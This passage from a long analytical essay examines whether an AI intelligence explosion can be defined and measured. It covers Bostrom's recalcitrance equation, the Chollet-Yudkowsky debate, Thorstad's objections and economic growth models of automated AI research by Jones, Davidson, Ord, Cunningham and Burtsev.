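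Benthall says that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance, which seems unfair. According to *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom expected diminishing returns from better diet, from drugs and eventually from improvements to simulated brains. He thought the recalcitrance of AI software was hard to judge but might be very low, because a project might be one insight short of success, buy far more hardware, or have its machine read the whole internet. *Superintelligence 6* calls it odd that such easy gains would still be unused when a machine reached human level. This objection was right about the internet, at least, since developers trained language models on much of it without waiting for human-level AI.

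Bostrom concluded that the step from human level to superintelligence would probably take somewhere between minutes and years, though he did not exclude decades.

### What the terms would be measured in

Benthall notes that Bostrom gives no units for intelligence, optimisation power or recalcitrance. The reading-group guide correctly calls the equation, dI/dt = O/R, "true by definition". If R means whatever effort it takes to gain a unit of intelligence, no observation could contradict the equation. It becomes a claim about the world only when somebody can measure effort and intelligence separately and predict how R will change.

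Effort is the easiest of the three to measure, because one could count full-time researchers and adjust for their skill. The unit of recalcitrance would then be researcher-months per point of intelligence, though a point is still undefined. But Bostrom's example also adds human effort to machine intelligence, as c + I, which requires a way to convert one into the other. He supplies one by assuming that a machine with twice the intelligence does twice as much design work, which is close to Chalmers's proportionality thesis.

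A commenter in the reading group asked how to compare the intelligence of computers of different power. If one computer does twice as many calculations as another in the same time, is it twice as intelligent, or is it more intelligent by some fixed amount because it can forecast the weather a few days further ahead?

Whether recalcitrance falls depends on the scale we use to measure intelligence. If we replace I with its logarithm J, the history in Bostrom's example obeys dJ/dt = c + eᴶ. The effort is the same as before, but recalcitrance is now constant. Improvement therefore no longer gets easier, although nothing about the machine or the research has changed. Intelligence still becomes infinite at 18 months on both scales.

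The same ambiguity affects Thorstad's reply to Bostrom. He objects that Moore's law did not continue with constant effort, citing economists' estimate that the research effort behind each doubling of chip capacity rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He concludes that recalcitrance, which he defines as effort per unit, has been rising. But a late doubling adds far more units than an early one. At one doubling every two years, capacity rose about three-million-fold over the period, so the effort per added unit fell by a factor of about 165,000. If intelligence kept pace with hardware, it would still go to infinity in Bostrom's equation with these figures. Thorstad therefore needs his other objection, that intelligence does not keep pace with hardware.

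Benthall's way round the missing units is to choose a task. He picks prediction, since it is useful for almost any goal, and models the machine as a Bayesian reasoner, which starts with some probabilities and updates them on data. Such a machine can improve in four ways:

- It can calculate its updates more accurately, but never better than perfectly.
- It can calculate them faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
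- It can start with better probabilities. Benthall says it has no intelligent way of choosing them itself, because anything it learns from the world counts as data.
- It can get better data, but for that it has to deal with the world outside.

Benthall concludes that a machine can't get far by rewriting its own software, and that the price of hardware and data will determine whether its intelligence can keep accelerating. This argument is more concrete than anything in Bostrom's equation. But a limit slows a machine only when the machine gets near it, and Benthall doesn't estimate how far present software is from the best possible.

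### Chollet's case against an explosion

François Chollet, the creator of the deep learning library Keras, centred his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* on intelligence's dependence on the outside world. He argued against the idea of a "seed AI", a machine slightly better than people at general problem-solving that designs better machines and soon far surpasses us. Yudkowsky, who had coined the term "seed AI" in 1998, answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He wrote that he was only judging Chollet's arguments, not making the full case for an explosion.

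Chollet begins by denying that general intelligence exists. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random guessing across all possible problems. Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but says that all possible problems don't occur equally often in the real world. If every sequence of heads and tails were equally likely, the next flip would be 50-50 even after a thousand heads in a row, and nobody could learn anything. Real sequences have patterns, and some methods can find more kinds of pattern than others.

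His example is Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next flip a probability of heads of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), which is 5/6 after four heads and no tails. A rule that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias. Laplace's rule does about as well on that coin after a couple of hundred flips, and it also works for coins with any other bias. A person is more general still. If the flips keep repeating heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads every time, while a person notices the pattern and predicts each flip.

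This deals with the theorem, but Yudkowsky calls the ordering informal, and it only ranks the methods. It doesn't measure how many times more general a person is than Laplace's rule, and a claim that something is "orders of magnitude" more intelligent needs that kind of measurement.

Chollet's next premise is that a mind needs a suitable body and upbringing. He argues that a human brain in an octopus might never learn to use eight limbs, and that children who grow up in the wild do not develop human intelligence. He compares improving the brain alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more. Yudkowsky replies that needing some experience is different from needing a lot of it. Human Go players learn from other people and from a huge number of recorded games. AlphaGo Zero, a program by Google DeepMind, started from nothing and surpassed them all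 after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky also argues that there was no selection pressure for a brain that could develop without company, because human children nearly always have some.

AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a machine can do without accumulated human knowledge in one field. Go suits this way of learning because every game has a clear winner and can be played entirely on a computer. Ord notes that much recent progress in AI has similarly relied on training with answers that a computer can check, and that performance may level off where no such check exists. In AI research, a program can quickly test whether one algorithm runs faster than another, but finding out whether a new design makes a better large model may take a long training run.

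Chollet also argues from exceptional people. If the brain were what mattered, he says, those with the highest IQs would solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable and take over the world, which they don't. This is his weakest premise, because differences among people are too small to show the limits of machines. Yudkowsky points out that Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than normal or ten thousand times faster, and that nobody could have worked out from the cleverest chimpanzee that humans would walk on the Moon. But differences among people also can't show what a much larger or faster mind would achieve. On that point, Yudkowsky says only that it is easy to imagine worlds where such a mind achieves a great deal.

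The premise closest to Good's argument concerns who designs AI. Chollet argues that no single person can build a machine more intelligent than a person, though civilisation may eventually do so with its billions of brains, books and computers. He says a single AI will be no more able than a single person to build something better than itself, and that brains were never an important bottleneck in AI design. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky points to cases where one mind beat many, such as Garry Kasparov's 1999 chess win against thousands of people who coordinated online with the help of four strong players. He also guesses that AI might progress fifty times faster if researchers thought a thousand times faster but their computers stayed the same, and at most five times faster if only the computers became a thousand times faster.

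If those guesses are roughly right, Chollet is wrong about the bottleneck. But they are guesses. The chess game is also a poor model of research, because thousands of people can run different experiments at once but can't usefully share the choice of one move.

Finally, Chollet says that self-improving loops are everywhere and do not explode. Better robots build better robots, larger empires conquer more land, and richer investors make more money, but other parts of the system become bottlenecks and progress ends up linear or S-shaped. His main example is science. He thinks physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. Yudkowsky answers that the world economy has grown exponentially despite bottlenecks, and that some loops, such as the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon, are enormously faster than others. He adds that a process with limits can still be too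 powerful to withstand, as a supernova is. He broadly agrees with Chollet about recent science but blames bureaucracy.

Each of them has chosen a measure that suits his case. World output is measured in money and may grow exponentially while our ability to solve problems does not. Chollet's comparison of two half-centuries of physics depends on his own judgment of how important each discovery was. Someone who weighed relativity and quantum mechanics differently could conclude that progress in physics had sped up or slowed down.

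### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet offered a more careful measure in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), where he defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Thorstad mentions it as one way to quantify intelligence. The definition considers a range of tasks, and takes into account the system's priors (what it has built in from the start), its experience, and how hard it is to generalise from that experience to the task. Much simplified, the score on one task is:

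difficulty of generalising / (priors + experience)

Suppose two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, and each starts with built-in knowledge worth 100 practice games. The first needs 1,100 more games and the second needs 500. The totals are 1,200 and 600, so the second program is twice as intelligent on this task. Skill alone does not count as intelligence, because a machine programmed with perfect play would win every game without having learnt anything.

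On this definition, "twice as intelligent" has a clear meaning once somebody has chosen the tasks and a way to count built-in knowledge. An intelligence explosion would require an efficient learner to design a more efficient one, which would design another more efficient still. Much of what makes AI systems better would not count as greater intelligence. Training a system on ten times as much data may make it more skilful, but it also uses more experience. A machine that passes everything it knows to its successor makes the successor more capable, but also increases the successor's built-in knowledge. If computing power is also an input, which Ord lists as a possibility, buying more of it would not count either.

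There may also be little room to improve. If each successor of the second program needs half as much practice as the one before, the practice falls from 500 games to 250, 125 and so on. But the built-in knowledge still counts as 100, so the total never drops below 100 and the score never rises more than sixfold. To improve further, the machines would have to use less built-in knowledge or take on harder tasks. Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, also has a ceiling, because its score is the share of puzzles solved. In each puzzle, the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids.

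Efficient learning could still drive a feedback loop in research ability. Research often involves new problems with few examples to learn from, so a machine that learns quickly might be a much better researcher. Research ability might then explode while Chollet's measure rose only modestly.

### Thorstad's doubts about growth

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to human intelligence. He disputes only the growth that is supposed to follow. He notes that most believers in the singularity expect machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, so fast growth would have to continue for a long time.

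He starts with the burden of proof, arguing that sustained growth of this kind is so rare that claiming it will happen requires extraordinary evidence, not just a few suggestive considerations. For example, world population grew exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but United Nations projections from 2019 have it levelling off at around 11 billion.

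His second reason is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easily fooled fish near the surface are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Thorstad agrees that machines can hold more knowledge than a person can, but says the easy ideas run out no matter who does the research.

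The third is bottlenecks. If nine tenths of a process can become arbitrarily fast and the remaining tenth can't speed up, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. The fourth is physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if they draw too much power, and new factories cost billions of dollars.

These are good reasons to expect growth to slow eventually, but we can't tell from them when it will. Thorstad himself says that diminishing returns may not much threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Even with the bottleneck in his example, a year's progress would take about five weeks. That would rule out Bostrom's curve, but Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare for just this sort of compression.

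Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad objects that this comparison samples one moment early in computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high over many rounds of improvement. Thorstad also accuses Chalmers of conflating intelligence with design ability. Many people of Turing's time may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers.

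Chalmers could drop the word "intelligence" and speak only of design ability, as he does in the version of his argument that uses G and H. Thorstad replies that the example then fails for other reasons. Turing's computer arguably had no ability to design anything, and Turing's achievements suggest that his design ability was far above average, so the difference between designers was not small. Both replies seem right, and they leave the proportionality thesis without its main example, though they don't show that the thesis is false.

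### Thirty-three million times more intelligent

Thorstad's fifth reason is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. A leading chip had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, an increase of about 33 million times, or 25 doublings in fifty years. If intelligence rose in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which Thorstad thinks many readers will find implausible. He says anyone who accepts that claim must explain what "intelligent" means in it, and why intelligence in that sense should bring a proportional increase in the ability to design machines.

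Alternatively, each doubling of transistors might add an equal step of intelligence. Computers would then have gained 25 steps since 1972, but we couldn't say how many times more intelligent they had become, because a scale of steps has no true zero. For example, the logarithm of the transistor count has roughly tripled since 1972 if we count transistors singly, but has risen about fifteenfold if we count them in thousands.

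To show that performance rises in steps, Thorstad cites work by Thompson and colleagues (2022) on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially but performance improved only linearly. Performance in chess and Go was measured by Elo rating.

Ord, however, objects to calling progress in chess linear, because Elo ratings are logarithms of playing strength. Under the usual formula, a lead of 120 points means about twice the strength, and a lead of 400 means ten times. The table uses an illustrative gain of 60 points for every doubling of computing power.

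| Doublings | Computing power | Rating gain | Playing strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 60 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 32 | 300 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 600 | 32 |
| 20 | about a million | 1,200 | 1,000 |

If computing power doubles at regular intervals, the program's rating rises linearly but its strength grows exponentially, so Thorstad can't use chess ratings to show that progress is merely linear. But part of his claim still holds when progress is measured by strength, because in the table a million times the computing power brings only a thousand times the strength. Strength would grow in proportion to computing power if each doubling added 120 points.

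Ord's point about logarithms applies to chess and Go, but not automatically to Thorstad's other examples. The number of days ahead that a weather forecast remains useful is an ordinary quantity with a true zero. If each extra day takes a fixed multiple of the computing power, it is natural to describe the improvement as linear. Thorstad's evidence is therefore stronger for weather forecasting than for chess, though few people would treat the length of a forecast as a measure of intelligence.

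He also invited believers to produce a plausible measure that showed consistent exponential growth, and said that nobody had. The evaluation group METR has since offered a candidate, the "time horizon", which rates an AI system by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Ord reports that time horizons on routine professional computer work have grown exponentially, or perhaps faster, in recent years. The time horizon meets Thorstad's request better than chess does, since hours are a proper unit and the tasks resemble real work. But Ord warns that even a system with an infinite time horizon could lack creativity or the ability to learn from little data.

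### What a feedback loop could do with poor returns

All this evidence comes from machines that people improved, though AI systems may have helped their developers in recent years. Chess programs, for example, did not design their successors. The evidence can show how much ability a given increase in computing power adds, but an intelligence explosion also depends on how much that ability speeds up the next increase.

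The distinction matters because a loop can accelerate even if Thorstad is right about returns. Let C be computing power, and suppose that intelligence is only ln C, so that each doubling adds an equal step. Suppose also that the percentage growth rate of computing power is proportional to the intelligence of the machines working on it. Then, in suitable units:

dC/dt = C ln C

Intelligence on this scale grows exponentially, and computing power grows as a double exponential. Thorstad is right that exponential growth in intelligence would require super-exponential growth in computing, but in this loop the machines would produce that growth in computing.

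Physical limits would stop the acceleration fairly soon if better hardware were the only way to sustain it. If each doubling counts as an equal step, ten times the progress made between 1972 and 2022 means 250 doublings. That would require a chip with about 10⁷⁹ transistors, not far short of the usual estimates for the number of atoms in the observable universe. Better software could avoid that particular limit, which is partly why believers in the singularity emphasize it so much.

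The assumption that growth is proportional to intelligence is no better supported by evidence than Bostrom's assumption that recalcitrance falls. Thorstad's case is therefore strongest as a demand for evidence. Neither Bostrom nor Chalmers measured how much faster research goes when the researchers are more capable, so their arguments don't establish that growth will accelerate, though Thorstad's examples don't rule it out either.

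## 1995 to 2026: growth models replace intelligence with quantities that can be estimated

Economists have spent decades studying how the speed of research in other industries responds to the effort that people put into it, and many recent models of AI progress start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each one. The exponent λ accounts for researchers who duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.74 times as fast. The exponent β accounts for good ideas running out. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate of A falls by about 29 per cent each time A doubles.

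With a fixed number of researchers, growth therefore keeps slowing. As Ord recounts it, Jones explains that technology has still grown exponentially because better technology allowed the population to grow exponentially too. The percentage growth rate of A is δL^λ A^(−β), which stays constant only if λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, a research workforce that grows by 1 per cent a year improves technology by 1.6 per cent a year.

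Economists can therefore estimate λ/β, which Chan and colleagues call r, by dividing the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. They don't need to know λ or β separately.

### When the product does the research

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) builds on Jones's approach. In the model, as Ord describes it, AI can do research as well as a person, and A is the efficiency with which AI uses computing power. Unlike intelligence, efficiency has an obvious scale with a true zero. If a new algorithm gets the same performance from half the computing power, A has doubled.

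Doubling A also lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If C is the computing power devoted to research, the amount of AI labour is L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The feedback loop adds λ to the exponent, which then exceeds 1 whenever λ is larger than β. Solomonoff's 1985 model has the same kind of loop, with cheaper hardware in place of more efficient software.

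If λ is 0.8, the exponent is 1.3 when β is 0.5 and 0.9 when β is 0.9. The table shows both cases, with k = δC^λ and A starting at 1.

| Years | A if β = 0.5 | A if β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 21 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 2,154 | 13.8 |
| 3.3 | 4.6 million | 17.3 |
| 10 | (already infinite) | 1,024 |

With β = 0.5, A goes to infinity after 1/0.3 years, or about 3.3. With β = 0.9, A always stays finite but still grows a thousandfold in ten years. After the first year, the values of A in the two cases differ by only about a quarter.

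Computing power affects only k. Ten times as much computing power multiplies k by about 6.3, so the infinity arrives after about six months instead of 3.3 years. But no fixed amount of computing power produces an infinity when β is 0.9.

Ord points out that this model describes an explosion in the number of researchers, not in their intelligence. He therefore calls it an efficiency explosion or, more precisely, a labour explosion. A company that starts with 10,000 AI researchers and improves its efficiency a thousandfold ends up with ten million of the same ability. Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. He says nobody has yet modelled an actual intelligence explosion.

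The lower bound holds only if all those researchers can find something useful to do. In Jones's equation, λ stays the same however many there are. With λ = 0.8, going from a thousand researchers to a million makes progress 251 times as fast, and so does going from a million to a billion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* rejects this extrapolation as implausible. More researchers help only to the extent that they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them simultaneously and recombine the results. If λ falls towards zero as the workforce grows, the exponent falls back towards 1 − β and growth slows. Even so, the article considers a technological explosion the probable result of automating research.

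### What the estimates can support

Published estimates of returns to AI research can seem contradictory because they describe different quantities. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's 2025 study, along with earlier work, for the finding that software progress does not sustain its own acceleration without further feedback loops. This finding concerns the exponent 1 − β when people do the research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) reports that earlier estimates of r, the ratio λ/β, gave a substantial probability of a value above 1 in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Both findings can be true. For example, if λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, the exponent without AI labour is 0.5 and λ/β is 1.6.

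Ho and Whitfill still call the evidence for increasing returns highly uncertain, because the data are weak and the models are misspecified. One problem is that, besides labour, AI research uses computing power to run experiments. If ten million automated researchers must share the same chips, many of them may spend their time waiting. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how far labour can replace this computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

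A laboratory could test this directly by randomly assigning its teams different amounts of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues admit that this would be expensive, so they suggest instead asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Managers' guesses are weak evidence, but they would be better than what is available now.

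In Davidson and colleagues' model, progress can accelerate even if software can't accelerate by itself. The model has a network of research sectors, in which progress in one makes research in others more productive, and an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. For example, suppose that software and hardware each have an exponent of 0.7, so neither can keep accelerating alone, but a 1 per cent improvement in either one also speeds up progress in the other by 0.4 per cent. If both improve by 1 per cent, progress in each becomes 1.1 per cent faster, which is above the 1 per cent needed to keep accelerating.

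In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. They call the simulation simple, and it assumes full automation of software research, so six years isn't a forecast from today. They add that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. That may be right, but the argument then depends on that speed.

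### The time around the loop

Jones's equation treats progress as continuous, so each tiny improvement immediately helps with the next. Ord's objection that real research proceeds in rounds therefore applies to all the models above. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth round, which he calls the generation time, and let ΔAₙ be the gain in A from that round. Ord's theorem is that a singularity occurs, with A going to infinity at a finite date, if and only if the sum of the Tₙ is finite and the sum of the ΔAₙ is infinite.

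Infinitely many generations fit into a finite time only if the generation time shrinks fast enough. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the generation time approaches zero, but the total time still grows without limit. If the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is about 100.6 years.

Larger gains cannot make up for rounds that shrink too slowly. Ord compares two loops:

- The nth round takes 1/n years, and each round multiplies A by 2^A. There is no singularity.
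- The nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. There is a singularity.

If both loops start with A = 1, the one without a singularity grows to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after about two years reaches a number with 620 digits. In that time the singular loop grows only to about 3.1, and it takes more than 98 more years to reach infinity. The loop that never reaches infinity is therefore far more worrying over the next decade.

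Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips might take decades, and designing a better training method might take months. An AI system could redesign its own scaffold, the software that surrounds the model and directs its work, in seconds. But the scaffold is a small part of what makes AI better at research, so Ord expects such quick loops to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes. Eth and Davidson also considered systems that make their successors faster to train, which shortens the loop, but they did not suggest that this could continue indefinitely.

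If generation times reach a minimum, an explosion might have several phases. At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially. As AI takes over, the generations get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once they can't get any shorter, growth may be exponential again, at a much higher rate, until capability approaches a ceiling. Ord warns against assuming that this ceiling is the theoretical maximum of intelligence. Progress could stop earlier because of the hardware, the type of algorithm, the training data, or some limitation of the AI that started the process.

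A shrinking doubling time does not make A infinite at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks too. Suppose a company releases one system a year, and A goes from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. The doubling time halves each year, from 3.6 months to 1.8 and then to 0.9. If the pattern continues, the doubling time approaches zero, but A stays finite at every date because there is only one step a year.

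A rising growth rate does not by itself mean that a measure will reach infinity at a finite date. If a measure grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 in the next and 30 in the month after, Ord notes that continuing the pattern gives roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months. The measure grows more than a thousandfold in the first year and about three trillionfold in two years, but it is finite at every date. Someone who knows only the power-law equation will wrongly conclude that it is heading for infinity.

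In general, finite data cannot show whether growth will be singular, because that depends on the loop's entire future course. Ord still counts an exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion. He suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times. This seems a good idea even for those who doubt that capability has a meaningful scale, because anyone can measure a development cycle in days.

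### Infinities that come from the measure

Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without bound unless the other does too. A measure and its logarithm are similar, so if one reaches a singularity, the other does too, but one can grow super-exponentially while the other does not. For example, a measure that grows as e^(t²) eventually overtakes every exponential, but its logarithm is t², which every exponential eventually overtakes. A true singularity is therefore easier to define without choosing a scale than super-exponential growth is. This is a little awkward, because Ord thinks a true singularity is unlikely and super-exponential growth is more plausible.

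Measures that aren't similar can differ even on whether there is a singularity. Physicists faced a version of this problem after Karl Schwarzschild published his description of a black hole in 1916. His mathematics had a singularity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it was only an artefact of the coordinates. The singularity at the centre remains in any coordinates. Ord applies the same distinction to his example of the average time a system runs between mistakes.

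Suppose a system gets 10 per cent of its tasks wrong, and its error rate falls by one percentage point a month.

| Month | Tasks done correctly | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 9.9 | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100% | infinite |

The last column is an exact hyperbola that goes to infinity in month 10, but only because the system stops making mistakes on that kind of task. Someone who plotted only that column might announce a singularity for that month.

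METR's time horizon has a similar weakness. METR tests how an AI system's success rate changes as tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the task length at which the system succeeds at a chosen rate, often half the time. The measured horizon can't currently go to infinity, because the tasks Ord describes take people at most 16 hours and METR says this version can't measure longer horizons.

Ord's objection would apply even if METR had an endless supply of longer tasks and people to time on them. An infinite time horizon would mean only that a system could reliably do the kind of tasks METR tests, however long they were. Another system might still be much more capable, even at computer tasks, because it could solve harder ones with less computing power. Ord also doubts that a longer horizon would shorten the generation time much, because the horizon measures the length of the tasks a system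 can complete, not how fast it works. The time horizon can still be useful for comparing the systems of 2026, but Ord's objection is a good reason not to extrapolate the curve to infinity and call the result superintelligence.

### A loop in which capability cancels out

Cunningham and colleagues, an economics team whose lead author works at METR, avoid some of these difficulties by using a different condition. They define "self-sustaining acceleration" as AI progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute, and ask when it can occur. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, a much stricter meaning than Good's.

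In their basic model, algorithmic efficiency A raises AI capability C, and both affect how quickly researchers find further improvements in efficiency. There are two routes by which a higher A can speed up its own growth. Existing algorithms may make new ones easier or harder to find, and more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, which helps with the research. Progress keeps accelerating if:

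(effect of A on the rate of improvement) + (effect of C on the rate of improvement) × (effect of A on C) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity. Suppose the direct effect is 0.5, a 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises capability by 2 per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in capability speeds up improvement by 0.3 per cent. The sum is 0.5 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.1, so progress accelerates. If a shortage of human judgment or experimental computing cuts the 0.3 to 0.2, the sum is 0.9 and progress slows.

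The scale of C doesn't affect the result. If somebody measures capability by the square of C, a 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises capability by 4 per cent instead of 2, but a 1 per cent rise in capability has half its former effect on research, so the product of the two effects is still 0.6. The same holds for any smooth rescaling that keeps systems in the same order, because capability is only a step between efficiency and the rate of improvement. Chalmers needed a meaningful scale for the ability that amplifies itself, whereas here capability needs only a ranking with smoothly varying numbers. Only efficiency must have a true zero, and it has one.

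I think this is the best technical answer to the complaint that nobody can measure intelligence, but the condition shows only whether algorithmic efficiency will accelerate.

### Nine per cent against fifteen

To estimate the strength of the loop, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental computing into a single quantity called research effort, and rewrite the condition as a product of three factors:

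1. The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both have tripled every year, so this factor is 1.
2. The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5. In practice, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI.
3. The response of research effort to capability is the unknown.

Each extra ECI point must raise research effort by about 15 per cent (1/6.5) for the product to exceed 1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. In this model, Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

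To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies from around that time had not established that AI made engineers faster, and one found that it slowed them down. In 2026, Anthropic staff estimated their own speed-up from Claude at about fourfold. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop wasn't strong enough over this period. Reaching the threshold would have required a speed-up of e^(16/6.5), or nearly twelvefold.

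They think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4 per cent per point. A speed-up on engineering tasks also overstates the rise in research effort, because labour is only one input.

But the 9 per cent is an average over a period in which the return was probably rising. If all the gain had come from the last eight points and none from the first eight, the recent return would be about 17 per cent a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the return has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

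The 15 per cent threshold is no more certain. The table shows how it changes with other estimates of yearly efficiency growth that Cunningham and colleagues list, assuming research effort still triples each year.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Initial training, at the largest scale | 0.83 | 18% |
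| 3 times | Initial training | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All algorithmic progress | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | All algorithmic progress | 2.10 | 7% |

In the last row, 9 per cent would be enough. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough, and it can't settle whether the loop was above the threshold in 2026. They do identify the numbers that laboratories would have to publish to settle the question, and ask for them in some detail.

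How much capability rises with efficiency is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from the effect of training compute, assuming that doubling efficiency raises capability as much as doubling compute. Work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues suggests that algorithmic progress has mostly helped large training runs. In the extreme case, better algorithms add nothing until there is enough computing power to exploit them, so a loop with a fixed supply of chips stalls. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were working with large runs. An AI that had to improve itself on a fixed supply of chips might look for different algorithms.

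Some evidence suggests that AI agents doing research exhaust the easy improvements quickly. METR tested how much agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, as spending on the agents increased. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up. The agents' first improvements were cheap, but their progress largely stopped after a few thousand dollars. The result comes from a single run on a single task, so it is weak evidence about what a large laboratory could achieve.

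### Fast progress and amplified progress

Since the loop's strength is so hard to measure, one might hope to detect a strong loop simply by watching how fast AI improves. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, argues that this won't work. His model has a reproduction number, much like that of an epidemic:

R = χa/σ

Here, a is how much an improvement in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. With a = 3, χ = 0.5 and σ = 2, R is 0.75, and the effects of a small improvement fade over successive development cycles. If the laboratory gets better at using what its AI discovers and χ rises to 0.8, R is 1.2 and the effects grow.

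The ordinary pace of research doesn't appear in the formula. A laboratory with a large budget can make rapid progress while R is below 1, and a laboratory where R has just passed 1 may see nothing unusual for some time. Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-amplification. The length of the development cycle also limits how quickly the amplification can show. If R is 1.5 and an improvement takes six months to feed back into research, a small lead takes at least about ten months to double, however fast the research is. This fits Ord's emphasis on generation time.

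Laboratories also learn from one another, and Burtsev shows that this can push an industry above the threshold even if every laboratory is below it, for the same reason that software and hardware can accelerate together when neither can do so alone. A regulator who checked each company separately could therefore miss the loop.

In Burtsev's simulations, the time from human-level AI to superintelligence ranges from 72 years with no feedback to less than six months when a is 15. He chose the values of a to illustrate different kinds of behaviour, without direct estimates to constrain them. He also chose the thresholds for human-level AI (0.5) and superintelligence (0.8), on a scale that ends at 1, as illustrations. The simulations show how sensitive the outcome is to the feedback, but they are not evidence for any particular outcome.

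His measure of capability is more useful. He takes a fixed set of tasks and a fixed standard of performance, and averages the logarithm of the factor by which each task's cost has fallen. He calls this a "local coordinate" for research capability and doesn't claim that it measures intelligence in general. It works well for tasks that AI could already do at the start. A task that no system could do at any price had no finite starting cost, so he can include it only by using the cost of having people do it. The same weighing problem frustrated Chan and colleagues.

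Whether a small advantage "amplifies" can also depend on whether efficiency is measured on a logarithmic scale, as it is for Burtsev's threshold. Suppose efficiency doubles every year and one laboratory is a month ahead of another. The lead stays the same when measured in doublings but doubles every year when measured in units of efficiency.

### How much of the objection remains

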